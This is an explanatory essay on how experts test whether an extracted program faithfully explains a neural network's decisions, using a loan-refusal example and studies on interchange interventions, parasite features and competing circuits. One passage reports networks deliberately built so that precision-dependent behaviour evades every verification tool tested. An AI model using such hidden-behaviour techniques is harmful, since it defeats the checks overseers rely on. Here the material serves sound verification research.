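| All | 980 of 1,000 (98%) | 1,000 of 1,000 (100%) | 800 of 1,000 (80%) |
| Accepted by the network | 800 of 800 (100%) | 800 of 800 (100%) | 800 of 800 (100%) |
| Refused by the network | 180 of 200 (90%) | 200 of 200 (100%) | 0 of 200 (0%) |
| Same facts as the disputed applicant | 180 of 180 (100%) | 180 of 180 (100%) | 0 of 180 (0%) |
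| One fact different | 0 of 20 (0%) | 20 of 20 (100%) | 0 of 20 (0%) |

P's 98% agreement is less impressive when a program that ignores the applicant scores 80%. If the lender refused only 5% of applicants, a program that accepted everyone would score 95%. The overall figure therefore means little unless the expert also reports agreement separately for refusals and acceptances.

P is wrong about all 20 people who had recently moved and had no debt, and right about everyone else in the records. These 20 are also the only people in the records who differ from the disputed applicant in exactly one fact. For an applicant who asks whether paying off the debt would have helped, they are more relevant than the 800 people who had neither debt nor a recent move.

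An overall figure can also hide errors that fall mainly on one group. Suppose 50 of the 1,000 applicants belong to an ethnic minority, and 15 of the 20 who moved without debt are among them. P would then agree with the network on 35 of the 50 minority applicants (70%) and 945 of the other 950 (99.5%), but a regulator who saw only the overall 98% would have no reason to suspect the difference.

P would reach the 90% pass mark that Huang and colleagues used, easily on all applicants and barely on the refusals alone, even though its errors are systematic. Huang and colleagues also kept the shortest program that passed. This adds to the risk, because deleting a rule that affects only 3% of inputs shortens the program and still leaves 97% agreement. Choosing the shortest program was reasonable for their purpose of finding out whether small transformers contain simple programs at all, but it would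 be a bad way to choose a program for a dispute, where the applicant may be in the 3%.

The expert also has to specify what counts as the same answer. A program might reproduce every decision but get the scores wrong, which would matter if the lender also used the score to set interest rates. In *Spec2Weights*, Bhattacharjee, Farazi and colleagues (2026) tested five networks that a language model had written to calculate invented taxes. All five came within a dollar of the correct tax at every whole-dollar income up to $2 million, but none was always right to the cent, so whether they pass depends on the tolerance. Bhattacharjee and colleagues set theirs at one dollar before the language model wrote the networks. Parties to a dispute should likewise agree on a tolerance before anyone runs the tests.

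### What it means to find no mismatches

Q matches the network on all 1,000 past applicants, but records alone can't rule out mismatches on other people. Suppose a program and a network disagree on a share d of some population. If an expert draws n cases from it at random and independently, the probability of finding no mismatch is (1 − d)ⁿ. The largest d that still leaves a 5% chance of a clean result is given by:

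(1 − d)ⁿ = 0.05

d = 1 − 0.05^(1/n) ≈ 3/n

After n tests without a mismatch, the expert can say with 95% confidence that the program and the network disagree on at most about 3/n of the population. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.0. For 1,000 tests, the limit is 0.3%. For the 49,189 game states in which the Breakout programs matched the network, it would be about 0.006%, or one state in 16,000.

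However, this bound is valid only for independent draws from the relevant population, and states from the same game are not independent. The ball moves only a short way between states, so a program that matches the network on one state will probably match it on the next. If the states had come from 100 separate games, a cautious expert would count 100 draws rather than 49,189, and would conclude that at most about 3% of games contain a mismatch.

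Bhattacharjee and colleagues are similarly cautious about their own results. All 30 networks in one experiment passed, which gives a lower bound of 90.5% for the success rate if the tasks are independent. But the tasks came from only four families, such as calendars and tax schedules, so they recommend relying on a separate bound for each family. That bound is only 55% for a family with five successes out of five.

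The lender's past applicants may not be independent draws from the relevant population either. If the lender has started advertising to students, next year's applicants will move house more often than last year's. The bound also assumes that the program was finished before the test. If an analyst keeps adding questions to a decision tree until it matches the network's outputs for all 1,000 applicants, testing it on those applicants will find no mismatches, so the test needs cases that were not used to build the program.

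The evidence is also weaker for small groups. Q matches the network for all 20 people who had moved and had no debt, but with only 20 cases the true rate of disagreement could be as high as 14%. The records contain nobody with debt who had not moved, so they give no bound for that group.

### Changed facts and unusual inputs

An expert who can run the network can fill this gap by testing a made-up applicant who has debt and has not moved. The network accepts this applicant, which matches Q's output but not P's. Four runs cover every case when there are two yes-or-no facts, but 30 such facts have more than a billion combinations, so the expert has to choose which to test. The expert could sensibly start with the disputed applicant's data with one or two facts changed, and with values just above and below any limit in the program.

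Changing the application itself is safer than changing the numbers the network receives. The preprocessing might use the date of the last move to calculate both "moved in the past year" and "years at current address". If the expert changed only the first, the numbers would describe an applicant who had not moved in the past year but had lived at the same address for only three months.

Random tests are good at finding common errors but can easily miss rare ones. Bhattacharjee and colleagues took four networks known to be correct and changed one weight at a time, for example by setting it to zero or reversing its sign. They used exact methods to find which changes caused at least one wrong answer. Of the 567 changes that did, random tests with 20,000 inputs missed 42. The tests found every harmful change to a network that does 8-bit arithmetic but missed 29 of 158 in a network that chooses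 routes for internet traffic, because a single faulty route may affect only a small part of the address space. If an error affects one input in 100,000, 20,000 random tests have an 82% chance of missing it.

Such an error would hardly change the output agreement, but it would matter a great deal if the applicant whose decision is disputed were the one in 100,000. Someone with an unusual combination of facts should therefore ask for tests on similar cases, even if the program's overall score is excellent.

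A network can also behave differently outside the range in which anyone has tested it. One network in *Spec2Weights* calculates shortest paths. It passed every test on maps with up to 200 points but gives wrong answers for distances above 4,096. Another calculates US income tax to within $2 for incomes up to $2 million, but has a further error for single people with incomes above $3,029,200. Neither network flags these errors. An extracted program that computed shortest paths or taxes correctly would match these networks in normal use but misdescribe them outside it.

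Some mismatches on strange inputs don't count against a program. A Breakout program can differ from its network on impossible boards and still predict the network's moves in real games. Similarly, a lender can ignore a disagreement between a program and a network about an applicant aged 300. The test range should cover everyone who could plausibly apply, especially people like the disputed applicant.

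### Proving equivalence over a stated range

A formal proof can show that a program and a network give the same answer for every input in a stated range, including inputs nobody has tried. For the lender's network, running all four combinations of facts is such a proof. Larger ranges require a method that avoids running every input separately. Bhattacharjee and colleagues proved that one network correctly checks all 10¹⁶ possible 16-digit numbers against the checksum used for payment cards. They went through the digits one position at a time and tracked the distinct internal states that could arise, rather than trying every number. There were only 145 such states, and the proof took a tenth of a second.

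Another approach uses a solver, software that looks for an input on which the program and the network give different outputs. Any such input is a counterexample. If the solver proves that none exists, the two are equivalent over the stated range of inputs.

Bhattacharjee and colleagues certified 12 of 15 networks by these and similar methods. Their proofs compared each network with a written specification, but an extracted program could replace the specification. But a language model wrote all 15 networks, and most of their weights are small whole numbers or simple fractions, which keeps the proofs short. They certified no transformers and note that verifying neural networks is hard in general. For a lender's trained network, an expert might be able to prove equivalence only for inputs close to the disputed case, or not at all.

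A proof may also apply to a slightly different network from the one the lender runs. The usual verification methods check the output the network would give in exact arithmetic, but the deployed network rounds its calculations. Szász and colleagues built networks to exploit this difference. One classified 98.11% of handwritten digits correctly with 64-bit numbers but only 0.11% with 32-bit numbers. Another classified 98.11% correctly when a graphics processor handled ten images at a time but only 0.11% when it handled them one by one. Every verification tool they tested missed at least some of the planted behaviour. These networks were designed to deceive, so they show how large the difference can be but aren't evidence of its usual size.

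Bhattacharjee and colleagues close this gap for some networks by showing that no rounding takes place. The 32-bit format can store every whole number up to 2²⁴ exactly. Suppose a unit has whole-number weights w, inputs x and a constant b that it adds to the total. If

|w₁x₁| + |w₂x₂| + … + |b| ≤ 2²⁴

then every intermediate total is also a whole number within this limit, so the computer never has to round and the order of the additions doesn't matter. The lender's network passes easily, because for the disputed applicant the sum is |0 × 1| + |1 × 1| = 1. If every unit in a network meets this condition, a proof in exact arithmetic also holds for the 32-bit calculation. The same method works for simple binary fractions such as 1/4.

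Trained weights usually have too many digits for this. The alternative is to calculate the largest possible rounding error and check that it is too small to change the answer. For a network that reads Roman numerals, Bhattacharjee and colleagues found a total error of at most 0.0088, and it would take an error of about 0.5 to change the answer. An expert could check a single disputed decision the same way, by comparing the largest possible error with the distance between the score and the threshold.

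The proof has to cover the number format the lender used. The shortest-path network is correct up to a distance of 4,096 in the 32-bit format, but it is wrong from the first step in two common 16-bit formats. A lender that switched to a 16-bit format would need a new proof.

The second invented lender's network might follow R, which counts facts, or S, which starts by guessing ethnic origin. Even a complete proof of equivalence can't settle which it follows, because the proof would succeed for both programs.

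## Testing whether the program follows the network's internal steps

R and S give the same answers through different intermediate steps. An expert with the weights can change an activation while the network processes a case and see whether the decision changes as R predicts or as S predicts.

### Removing components and swapping activations

The simplest intervention of this kind is to remove a component, usually by fixing its activation at 0 or at its average over many cases. In the first lender's network, fixing the debt unit at 0 changes none of the 1,000 past decisions, which counts against P ("refuse if debt"). Fixing the move unit at 0 turns all 200 refusals into acceptances.

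Removing a component can show that it matters, but not what it contributes. Some parts of a network do the same thing in every case, and removing one can still change decisions. If two components carry the same information, removing only one may change nothing.

An interchange intervention is a more specific test. The expert runs the network on one applicant (the source), records an activation, and copies it into the same place while the network processes another applicant (the base). The expert then makes the same swap in the program and compares its answer with the network's. In the example below, the source is the disputed applicant, who had debt and had moved, and the base is an applicant who had no debt and had not moved.

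| Unit copied | Network's score | Network | Program's prediction |
|---|---|---|---|
| Debt unit | 0 × 1 + 1 × 0 = 0 | accept | P: refuse |
| Move unit | 0 × 0 + 1 × 1 = 1 | refuse | Q: refuse |

P fails and Q ("refuse if moved") passes. The reverse swap comes closer to answering the disputed applicant's question. If the expert copies the debt unit's value from someone without debt into the disputed case, P predicts an acceptance, but the score is still 1 and the network still refuses.

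Swaps can also distinguish R from S. If the network follows R, some activation holds the number of facts that are true. Copying that activation from any applicant with two of the facts into a homeowner with only a recent move should cause a refusal. If the network follows S, some activation holds the result of the first check, which is whether the applicant has both a recent move and a foreign account. Copying that activation into the same homeowner should cause a refusal if it comes from an applicant with both, but not if it comes from a tenant with a recent move and no foreign account.

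### Causal abstraction and interchange accuracy

These tests look for causal abstraction, which Geiger and colleagues define with an equation. In slightly simplified notation, it is:

τ(Run(L with i)) = Run(H with ω(i))

L is the detailed system (the network), H is the simpler one (the program), and i is an intervention on the network. "Run" means finishing the calculation and recording all the values. The function τ translates the network's values into the program's, and ω translates the intervention. H is a causal abstraction of L if the equation holds for every intervention that ω covers.

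For the applicant with neither fact, let i be "set the debt unit to 1". The network's values then translate into "debt: yes, decision: accept". Running P with debt set to yes gives "debt: yes, decision: refuse". The two results differ, so P is not a causal abstraction of this network if P's debt variable stands for the debt unit.

That last condition is the alignment map. A map can also link one variable to several units. Geiger and colleagues illustrate this with a small hand-built network for the puzzle about matching pairs. One hidden unit holds the first object's value minus the second's, another holds the reverse, and each holds 0 if its result would be negative. Under the map, "these two objects match" is true if the two units hold equal values.

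An extracted program will rarely pass every swap, so researchers report interchange accuracy:

interchange accuracy = (number of swaps after which program and network give the same answer) / (number of swaps tested)

For a single swap, the network and the program agree if

N(b, a ← a(s)) = P(b, v ← v(s))

where b is the base, s is the source, a is the activation and v is the program variable it stands for. The arrow means that the value from the source replaces the value from the base.

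Interchange accuracy depends heavily on which pairs the expert tests. If the expert draws bases and sources at random from the lender's past applicants, P's interchange accuracy for the debt unit is about 69%, even though the unit has no effect on the network's answer. Most of these swaps leave P's answer unchanged, and in those cases P usually agrees with the network. When a swap changes P's answer, P agrees with the network only about 1% of the time. A report of interchange accuracy should therefore also give the accuracy for swaps that change P's answer and the results for swaps into the disputed case.

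### Four axioms and a logic puzzle

Interchange accuracy compares only the final answers after a swap. Palumbo, Mangal and colleagues object in *Validating Mechanistic Interpretations* (2025) that this does not directly check whether the program's intermediate values match the network's. They divide the network N and the program H into the same number of steps, n, and propose four axioms that apply to every step i. In the table, α translates activations into the program's values, and γ translates those values back into activations.

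| Axiom | What the expert compares | Condition for input x |
|---|---|---|
| 1. Prefix equivalence | The results of the first i steps of both | αᵢ(N[1…i](x)) = H[1…i](α₀(x)) |
| 2. Component equivalence | The results of step i, with the program starting from the network's own values | αᵢ(N[1…i](x)) = H[i](αᵢ₋₁(N[1…i−1](x))) |
| 3. Prefix replaceability | The network's answer before and after the program takes over the first i steps | N(x) = N[i+1…n](γᵢ(H[1…i](α₀(x)))) |
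| 4. Component replaceability | The network's answer before and after the program takes over step i alone | N(x) = N[i+1…n](γᵢ(H[i](αᵢ₋₁(N[1…i−1](x))))) |

Each condition must hold for at least a fraction 1 − ε of the inputs, where ε is the error rate. Palumbo and colleagues estimate ε on a test set and report the upper end of a 95% confidence interval.

P shows why the first two axioms are not enough. Its first step looks up whether the applicant has debt, and the debt unit holds exactly this fact, so axioms 1 and 2 find no error in that step. To test axiom 3, the expert lets the program take over this step in the network. P supplies only the debt fact, so the expert has to fill the move unit with that unit's average over past applicants, which is 0.2. Every applicant then scores 0.2 and the network accepts them all, which changes 200 of the 1,000 decisions. The same test on Q changes no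 decisions.

The axioms also test steps in sequence because small errors can add up. In the worst case, a program with ten steps, each wrong 1% of the time, is wrong 10% of the time.

Palumbo and colleagues applied the axioms to a two-layer transformer that they had trained on a logic puzzle called 2-SAT. Each input is a list of ten conditions, such as "A is true or B is false", about at most five letters. The network has to say whether any choice of true and false for the letters satisfies all ten conditions, and it was right on 99.76% of test inputs. The program they extracted has three steps:

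1. Divide the text into its ten conditions.
2. Try out the possible choices of true and false. In the network, 34 hidden units do this, and each responds to particular choices.
3. Answer "yes" if any of the 34 units is on.

The second step has two versions. In the simple version, a unit is on if any choice on its list satisfies the conditions. The detailed version uses decision trees, because a choice that satisfies the conditions sometimes makes a unit less active. Both were tested on about 80,000 randomly generated inputs that had not been used in the analysis.

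| Step | Axiom 1 | Axiom 2 | Axiom 3 | Axiom 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Divide the text | 0.004% | 0.004% | 4.2% | 4.2% |
| 2. Try choices (simple) | 30.9% | 30.9% | 0.3% | 0.3% |
| 2. Try choices (detailed) | 18.2% | 18.2% | 1.3% | 1.3% |
| 3. Answer (after simple step 2) | 0.3% | 0.4% | 0.3% | 0.4% |
| 3. Answer (after detailed step 2) | 1.3% | 0.4% | 1.3% | 0.4% |

The 0.004% means that Palumbo and colleagues found no mismatches, since the 95% upper bound on the error rate after zero mismatches in 80,000 cases is about 3/80,000, or 0.004%. The simple version of step 2 gives better final answers than the other version, with an error rate of 0.3% against 1.3%, but it is worse at predicting which of the 34 units are on (30.9% against 18.2%). An expert who chose between them by output agreement would pick the less accurate account of the network's steps.

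The error rates also depend on what counts as a match. Palumbo and colleagues reasonably treated "A or B" and "B or A" as the same condition, since they mean the same thing. If order had mattered, the error rate for step 1 under axiom 1 would have been 84.9%. Their choice of values for axiom 3 is harder to judge. They counted a unit as on if its activation was above 0.5, but used a value of 2 for "on" when they substituted the program's step for the network's. Without this higher value, the substitution changed about 25% of the network's answers for the detailed version and 13% for the simple one.

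They also tested a published explanation of a network that adds numbers as on a clock with 113 hours. The explanation matched the network perfectly when they treated two intermediate values as equal if they had the same later effects. When they instead rounded the second step's values to one decimal place, the error rate was 100%. They acknowledge that the looser standard makes the first two axioms a weaker check on the network's internal behaviour.

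An opposing expert should ask what counted as a match in the tests, and whether anyone fixed that definition before seeing the results. Both networks tested were small and had exact rules to learn. Palumbo and colleagues consider their axioms necessary, but possibly not sufficient, for a valid explanation.

### Alignment maps that can match almost anything

Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025), in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma*, proved the theorem that Geiger and colleagues discuss, that an unrestricted alignment map can match a network to every program for its task. The proof covers interventions that copy values from other inputs. It assumes that:

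- it is possible to number the inputs one by one, as with texts or digital images
- different inputs always produce different activations in every layer
- in every layer, some set of activations can produce each possible answer
- the network has room for the program's steps in the right order, with at least one unit to spare in each layer
- the network gives the correct answer to every input, as the program does.

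R and S both satisfy the last assumption. Suppose the second lender's network has three hidden units, one each for the move, the rented home and the foreign account, and refuses anyone whose activations add up to more than 1.5. This network follows R. A homeowner who has moved and has no foreign account produces the activations 1, 0 and 0. If the expert changes the result of S's first check to "yes", S predicts a refusal. An unrestricted map can match this combination of homeowner and changed result to any activations that the network refuses, such as 0.9, 0 and 0.9, which add up to 1.8. It can do the same for every other combination, like a lookup table, so S passes.

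A linear map, which can use only weighted sums of activations, can't do this. For this network, no linear map makes S pass for every pair of applicants, but R passes with a simple linear map that gets R's count from the sum of the three units. Restricting the map therefore makes the test informative.

Sutter and colleagues also showed that software can find such maps in practice. They first used a small network trained on the matching-pairs puzzle. With linear maps, interchange accuracy fell substantially in the third layer, which seemed to show where the network stored the intermediate results. With non-linear maps, accuracy was close to perfect in every layer. The most complex maps reached over 80% accuracy even on an untrained network with random weights.

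The results for language models were more extreme. In one test sentence, Juana and Kristi find a mango and Kristi gives it to someone, and the model should name Juana. The proposed program checks the order of the names and then picks the right one. Sutter and colleagues tested this program on models with 31 million to 410 million weights. The two smallest never learned the task, but non-linear maps matched the program to models of every size, and perfectly to models with random weights. High interchange accuracy under such a map is therefore not evidence that a network follows the program, or even that it can do the task.

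However, the proof shows only that a suitable map exists, not that software could learn one that works on new cases. When Sutter and colleagues tested a map on sentences with names it had not been trained on, interchange accuracy was low. Linear maps also gave more sensible results, since in the largest model their accuracy rose roughly in step with the model's ability to do the task. Sutter and colleagues take this as an intuitive reason to prefer linear maps here, but say they can't justify this preference formally.

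### Parasite features

Linear maps can also mislead. *Parasite Features* (Sutter, Yao and colleagues, 2026) describes maps that connect two unrelated directions in a network's activations, one that reveals a fact about the input and another that changes the output. The resulting match is a parasite feature because it uses a pathway from the fact to the answer that the network does not normally use.

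A swap through a linear map works like this:

new activations = base activations + (source − base, measured along r) × w

The map reads the difference between the two cases along direction r and writes it along direction w. These directions are the same if the map only rotates the activations, but they can differ with other linear maps.

This is enough to make P score well. Suppose the lender's expert chooses a map that reads only the debt unit but writes to both the debt unit and the move unit. Copying "debt" into the applicant with neither fact now sets both units to 1, and the network refuses, as P predicts. For random pairs of past applicants, P's interchange accuracy rises from 69% to 98%. The network has not changed, and debt still has no effect on its decisions. The accuracy rises because the map itself copies the debt fact into the move unit.

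Sutter, Yao and colleagues proved that a suitable linear map exists if one direction separates the two kinds of input clearly enough and a second direction reliably controls the output. They proved a similar result for rotations under stricter conditions. They then looked for parasite features in real language models, using maps that rotate the activations and apply a further linear change to just two dimensions.

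In their first task, a male subject takes "is" and a female subject takes "are", a grammatical rule that no competent model of English would follow. They trained maps on 400 pairs of sentences and tested them on 50 others. In Pythia-1b, a model with about a billion weights, the swaps had strong effects in many layers, as if the subject's gender controlled the verb. Rotations alone worked less well. In GPT-2 Medium, rotations did about as well as the more flexible maps, possibly because the rotations were also finding parasite features.

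The second task is more worrying because the proposed program is plausible. When Llama 3.1 8B adds two-digit numbers, it might add the ones digits and carry a 1 to the tens if their total is above 9. For example, 27 + 64 = 91 needs a carry and 18 + 11 = 29 does not. If so, copying "no carry" from the second sum into the first should change the answer from 91 to 81. The researchers found a map for which such swaps worked. On its own, this would look like good evidence for the program.

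They then trained maps to make the same carry change the answer by 1, by 2 and so on up to 9, which makes no arithmetical sense. Each of these maps worked in at least 96.6% of cases. When they removed the two dimensions that the original map used, the model's accuracy at addition fell only from 99.1% to 98.8%. Removing two random dimensions left it at 99.12% on average. The model therefore seems to barely need the original map's dimensions for addition, although the researchers note that language models can sometimes compensate for a missing part. The model may still use a carry stored in a form these maps can't find.

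### Activations that no real case produces

An interchange intervention copies a value that occurred in a real case, but it can combine that value with others that never occur alongside it. The network's behavior in such a state may be weak evidence of how it reaches ordinary decisions.

Some unfamiliar combinations are harmless. Copying the debt unit's value into the applicant with neither fact produces the activations of someone who has debt and has not moved. The lender's records contain no such person, but one could apply. By contrast, the map that rescued P can add a copied debt to an existing move, which sets the move unit to 2. An applicant can only produce a 0 or 1 in that unit.

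*Parasite Features* summarises a debate about swaps that change the output by activating a normally dormant direction. Makelov and colleagues described such swaps in 2024. Wu and colleagues replied that the results are not necessarily wrong, because a genuine representation may lie partly in directions that later layers ignore. Grant and colleagues later distinguished between departures from normal activations that are harmless and those that trigger hidden pathways.

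An expert can compare the activations after a swap with those from real cases and report how unusual they are. But this check may miss a parasite feature. When the map for P sets both units to 1 for an applicant with neither fact, the resulting state is normal, because the disputed applicant produced the same one, but the network would not have reached it from the first applicant's data.

### Making the tests harder to pass by accident

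If the parties fix the permitted kind of map in advance, neither can try linear maps, fail, and then report a success with a complex one. But a strict limit can reject a correct program. For example, some language models seem to represent numbers along a helix, which a simple linear map may not capture. Whoever offers a program that fails under linear maps would need other evidence that it describes the network.

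The test swaps should also include cases that weren't used to fit the map and that differ from the fitting cases in more than small details. New names revealed the flaw in the map in the experiment with Juana and Kristi, but new examples don't reliably reveal parasite features. In a further experiment, Sutter, Yao and colleagues made Llama label a review positive or negative according to whether its topic was food or entertainment. The map still worked on nouns and adjectives it had not been trained on, and on average it made the intended label 37 times more probable relative to the other.

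Running the same procedure on an untrained network of the same design shows how much of the match comes from the map. If a program reaches 95% on the lender's network and 90% on one with random weights, most of the 95% isn't evidence of what the lender's network learned. For parasite features, a better control is to give the map an absurd target, as in the addition experiment. If the expert can make "debt" appear to control something it obviously doesn't, such as the language of the refusal letter, the same kind of map can't show that "debt" controls the refusal.

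The expert also needs to check that the pathway is active when the network runs normally, particularly in the disputed case. For P, deleting the debt from the disputed applicant's application and rerunning the network is enough. The debt unit falls to 0 but the move unit stays at 1, so the network has no pathway like the one the map used. In a larger network, the expert can check whether changing the fact in the application also changes the activations along the direction the map writes to. If it doesn't, the swap probably created the connection.

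This last check matters even if the program is correct. Suppose the tests show convincingly that the second lender's network follows S. If the refused applicant rents, has recently moved and has no foreign account, the result of the first check is "no", and the network refuses them under the second rule. If they rent, have recently moved and do have a foreign account, the result is "yes", but the network would still refuse them if it were switched to "no". The guess at ethnic origin decides the outcome only for a homeowner who has recently moved and has a foreign account.

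## Checking whether a different program passes the same tests

An expert may test one program thoroughly against the lender's network and still not know whether a different program would pass too. P ("refuse if debt") and Q ("refuse if moved") both reproduce the disputed refusal, and testing them on a million more applicants who all had debt and had all moved would not distinguish them. Researchers call an explanation non-identifiable if the evidence fits several incompatible explanations equally well. The expert therefore has to look for rival programs and for tests on which the programs give different answers.

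### Two copies of one fact

*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* illustrates the problem with a tiny network. Its input X is 0 or 1. Two internal units, A and B, each copy X, and the output Y is 1 if at least one copy is 1:

A = X, B = X, Y = A or B

An explanation of this network lists the units that produce the output. Researchers test the explanation on ordinary inputs by fixing the unlisted units at 0 and checking whether the output stays the same. They can also set a unit to a chosen value and compare the network's output with the explanation's prediction.

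| | X = 0 | X = 1 | X = 0, A set to 1 | X = 0, B set to 1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Network's output | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |
| "Neither unit" | 0 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| "A alone" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| "B alone" | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 |
| "A and B" | 0 | 1 | 1 | 1 |

On ordinary inputs, the explanations "A alone", "B alone" and "A and B" all match the network. Choosing the smallest explanation rules out the correct one, "A and B", and leaves a tie between the other two. No preference that treats units A and B alike can break this tie, because swapping them would leave the network unchanged.

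Setting one unit at a time does show which explanation is right. When A is set to 1 while X is 0, the network outputs 1, but "B alone" predicts 0. Only "A and B" is right in every column. Each of these changes is an interchange intervention, since it copies the value the unit has when X is 1. Setting a unit to 0 when X is 1 works too, because the network still outputs 1 while the explanation that lists only that unit predicts 0. But the expert has to compare the output with each explanation's prediction, because removing either unit leaves the output unchanged, which on its own could suggest that neither matters.

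If units A and B both copied the fact that an applicant had moved, the programs "A alone" and "B alone" would give the applicant the same reason. The difference would matter to a regulator who ordered the lender to stop using house moves, because if the lender deleted only A, the network would still use B to refuse the same people.

Redundancy can also hide a step that matters legally. For the second invented lender, R counts three facts (a recent move, a rented home and a foreign bank account), while S starts with a guess at ethnic origin, which is yes for anyone with both the move and the foreign account. Suppose the network runs a program T that does both, and refuses if the count is at least two or the guess is yes. Anyone with a yes guess already has at least two of the facts, so deleting the guess changes no decision. A search for the smallest explanation would therefore produce R,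 which omits the guess the applicant is complaining about. A court might decide that the guess is irrelevant if the count was enough for a refusal, but it can't consider the question unless someone reports the guess.

Adding tests can only shorten the list of explanations that fit perfectly. It is obvious which units to change when testing the tiny network, but *Dead Salmons* describes finding the right interventions in larger networks as an open problem, because a redundant pathway may be active only in some contexts.

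### Every explanation of a small network

Méloux, Portet and colleagues (2025), in *Everything, Everywhere, All at Once*, trained networks so small that they could list the possible circuits exhaustively. One network computes "exclusive or": it answers yes if exactly one of its two inputs is 1. It has two hidden layers of three units each. The researchers looked for explanations in two ways:

- **Starting from circuits.** They ran every possible circuit on its own, and 85 gave all the right answers. They then looked for ways to read each unit in these circuits as a logic gate, such as AND or OR, that fitted its activations. The average circuit had 535.8 such readings, which makes more than 45,000 in total.
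- **Starting from algorithms.** They took two algorithms for the task and searched for groups of units that could hold the intermediate steps with perfect interchange accuracy. They found 159 matches, with at least one for each algorithm.

As the hidden layers grew from two units to five, the median number of explanations rose from 38 to about 910,000 when the researchers started from circuits, and from 8 to about 3,700 when they started from algorithms. No network had exactly one reading of its circuits, and fewer than 2% had exactly one match for an algorithm.

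These counts overstate the problem for a dispute, because Méloux and colleagues treat the same algorithm in two different places as two incompatible explanations. An applicant seldom cares which units carry out a step. Many differences between algorithms are also harmless. "Either fact, but not both" and "one fact without the other" are different formulas for exclusive or, but they give an applicant the same information. The important finding for a court is that perfect interchange accuracy did not single out one algorithm, even when the researchers tried only two.

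The networks had much more capacity than such a simple task needs, which may partly explain the excess of explanations. When Méloux and colleagues trained a network on several logic functions at once, the number of explanations per function fell as they added functions, but only up to four. They also trained a larger network to tell handwritten zeros from ones, and found 3,209 working circuits in its last few layers alone. They acknowledge that none of these networks is close to a modern language model, but argue that anyone who thinks the problem disappears at scale should show why.

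### Circuits with almost nothing in common

Chen, Jin and colleagues (2026), in *All Circuits Lead to Rome*, found competing circuits in the language model GPT-2. In their main task, the model is given a text in which John and Mary go to a shop and John gives someone a drink, and it should name Mary as the recipient. Their software first finds a small set of connections that can do the task with all the others set to zero. It then searches again with a penalty for reusing any connection from the first set.

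Two circuits, with 1,158 and 1,289 connections, both chose the right name every time, but they shared only 96 connections, or 4.1% of the connections in either circuit. On eight other tests, pairs of circuits overlapped by 5% to 11%, and every circuit was at least 91% accurate.

Across 20 searches on the task with John and Mary, 7,382 connections appeared in at least one circuit, but only 11 appeared in all of them. Those 11 could do the task with over 90% accuracy on their own, and three of them reached 86.7%. Chen and colleagues argue that even these three are not an essential core, since removing any one of them from the full model leaves it at least 99.8% accurate. However, removing any two reduces accuracy to about 31%. The percentage of shared connections is therefore a poor measure of how much two explanations agree.

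The choice of circuit also depended on details that should not matter. One common method found different circuits when it went through a layer's attention heads in a different order. Another found different circuits when the researchers changed the names in the sentences.

### What 15,840 analyses would tell a regulator

An authority has reason to worry about this variation if it changes what a company files. Mahale tested this in August 2026 on GPT-2 small, using the task with John and Mary. Mahale varied seven choices an analyst has to make, including the method for finding a circuit, the way of switching off connections, the measure of success and the random seed. Every option came from published software.

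Fixed code then turned each circuit into a statement for the technical documentation that Annex IV of the AI Act requires. Each statement names the part of the model mainly responsible for the behaviour (early, middle or late layers) and describes the circuit as sparse, moderate or distributed. Of the 15,840 combinations of settings, 7,561 produced a statement.

Mahale measured disagreement by the probability F that two of these analyses give different statements:

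F = 1 − Σ n(n − 1) / (N(N − 1))

N is the total number of analyses, n is the number that give a particular statement, and the sum is over all distinct statements. F was 73.2%. The most common statement, "early layers, distributed", came from 41.1% of the analyses, and "late layers, sparse" came from another 28.5%. Two competent analysts could therefore attribute the same behaviour to different parts of the model, one to the early layers and the other to the late layers.

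| Condition | Pairs with different statements |
|---|---|
| All settings vary | 73.2% |
| Everyone uses the same measure of success | 59.4% |
| The statement leaves out circuit size | 57.3% |
| The statement leaves out circuit size, and the compared circuits are equally large | 27.1% |
| As in the previous row, but with randomly chosen circuits | 38.2% |

Circuit size explains much of the disagreement, but more than a quarter of pairs still differ on which layers are responsible after its effect is removed. Disagreement was higher among randomly chosen circuits (last row), which shows that the analyses found something real about the model.

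Mahale proposes that a company should be allowed to file a statement only if

π* ≥ 1 − α

where π* is the share of analyses that give the commonest statement and α is the share of dissent the authority will tolerate. At tolerances of 5%, 10% and 20%, π* would have to reach 95%, 90% and 80%. The 41.1% in the study fails all three. So does the vaguest statement for an affected person, which had only two possible versions and reached 72.9%.

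Suppose ten analyses of the first lender's network produce Q eight times and P twice. Then π* is 80%, which is just enough at a tolerance of 20%. F is 1 − (8 × 7 + 2 × 1) / (10 × 9), or about 36%, so more than a third of pairs of analyses give different explanations of why the network refused the applicant. An authority that adopts the criterion should probably ask for both figures.

To apply the criterion, a company would have to list the settings that a competent analyst could defend, cite a source for each, and publish the code that turns results into statements. It would also have to report how many analyses it discarded. The criterion is practical because the authority would not have to decide which settings are right.

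But this criterion measures agreement between analyses rather than truth. If all ten analyses left out the records of the 20 applicants who had moved and had no debt, all ten could produce P, and a false statement would pass with a π* of 100%. Vague statements also pass more easily. For example, "the network uses facts about the applicant" would pass but wouldn't be useful.

Mahale worked alone, on one model and one task, and had planned but not yet run a replication on a second model. In 52.3% of the settings, no circuit met a threshold fixed in advance. This excluded 0.3% of analyses under one measure of success and 77.9% under another. The 73.2% therefore describes only these settings, and there is no reason to expect the same figure for a lender's network.

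The statements are also far from what an applicant needs, because an applicant cannot tell from "early layers" which facts counted. The apparent contradiction between early and late layers may be partly a matter of emphasis, since two analysts could each describe one end of the same path. The three connections that Chen and colleagues identified in the same model form a single path of this kind, from the input to the first layer, then to an attention head in the eleventh of twelve layers, and then to the output.

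### Different circuits, perhaps one mechanism

Makou, Niu and colleagues (2026) make the main objection to Mahale's conclusion in *Many Circuits, One Mechanism*. They studied a copying task in which a model sees a sequence such as A B C D, then some unrelated words, then A B C again, and should continue with D. They ran the task with words at four frequencies, from rare to very common, and with a mixture. They extracted 75 circuits from five Pythia language models with 70 million to 1.4 billion weights.

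Makou and colleagues found different circuits for copying rare and common words, and those for rare words were larger. They tested each circuit on words of the other frequencies. Connections found only with rare words also helped with common ones, and vice versa. In the four larger models, the connections shared by most frequency groups recovered at least 99% of the circuits' performance. Interchange interventions also showed that activations from one frequency group worked in another. Repeated searches with words of the same frequency gave different circuits too, so much of the variation came from the search. A researcher who compared only the diagrams would have missed this and concluded that the models copy rare words by a special method.

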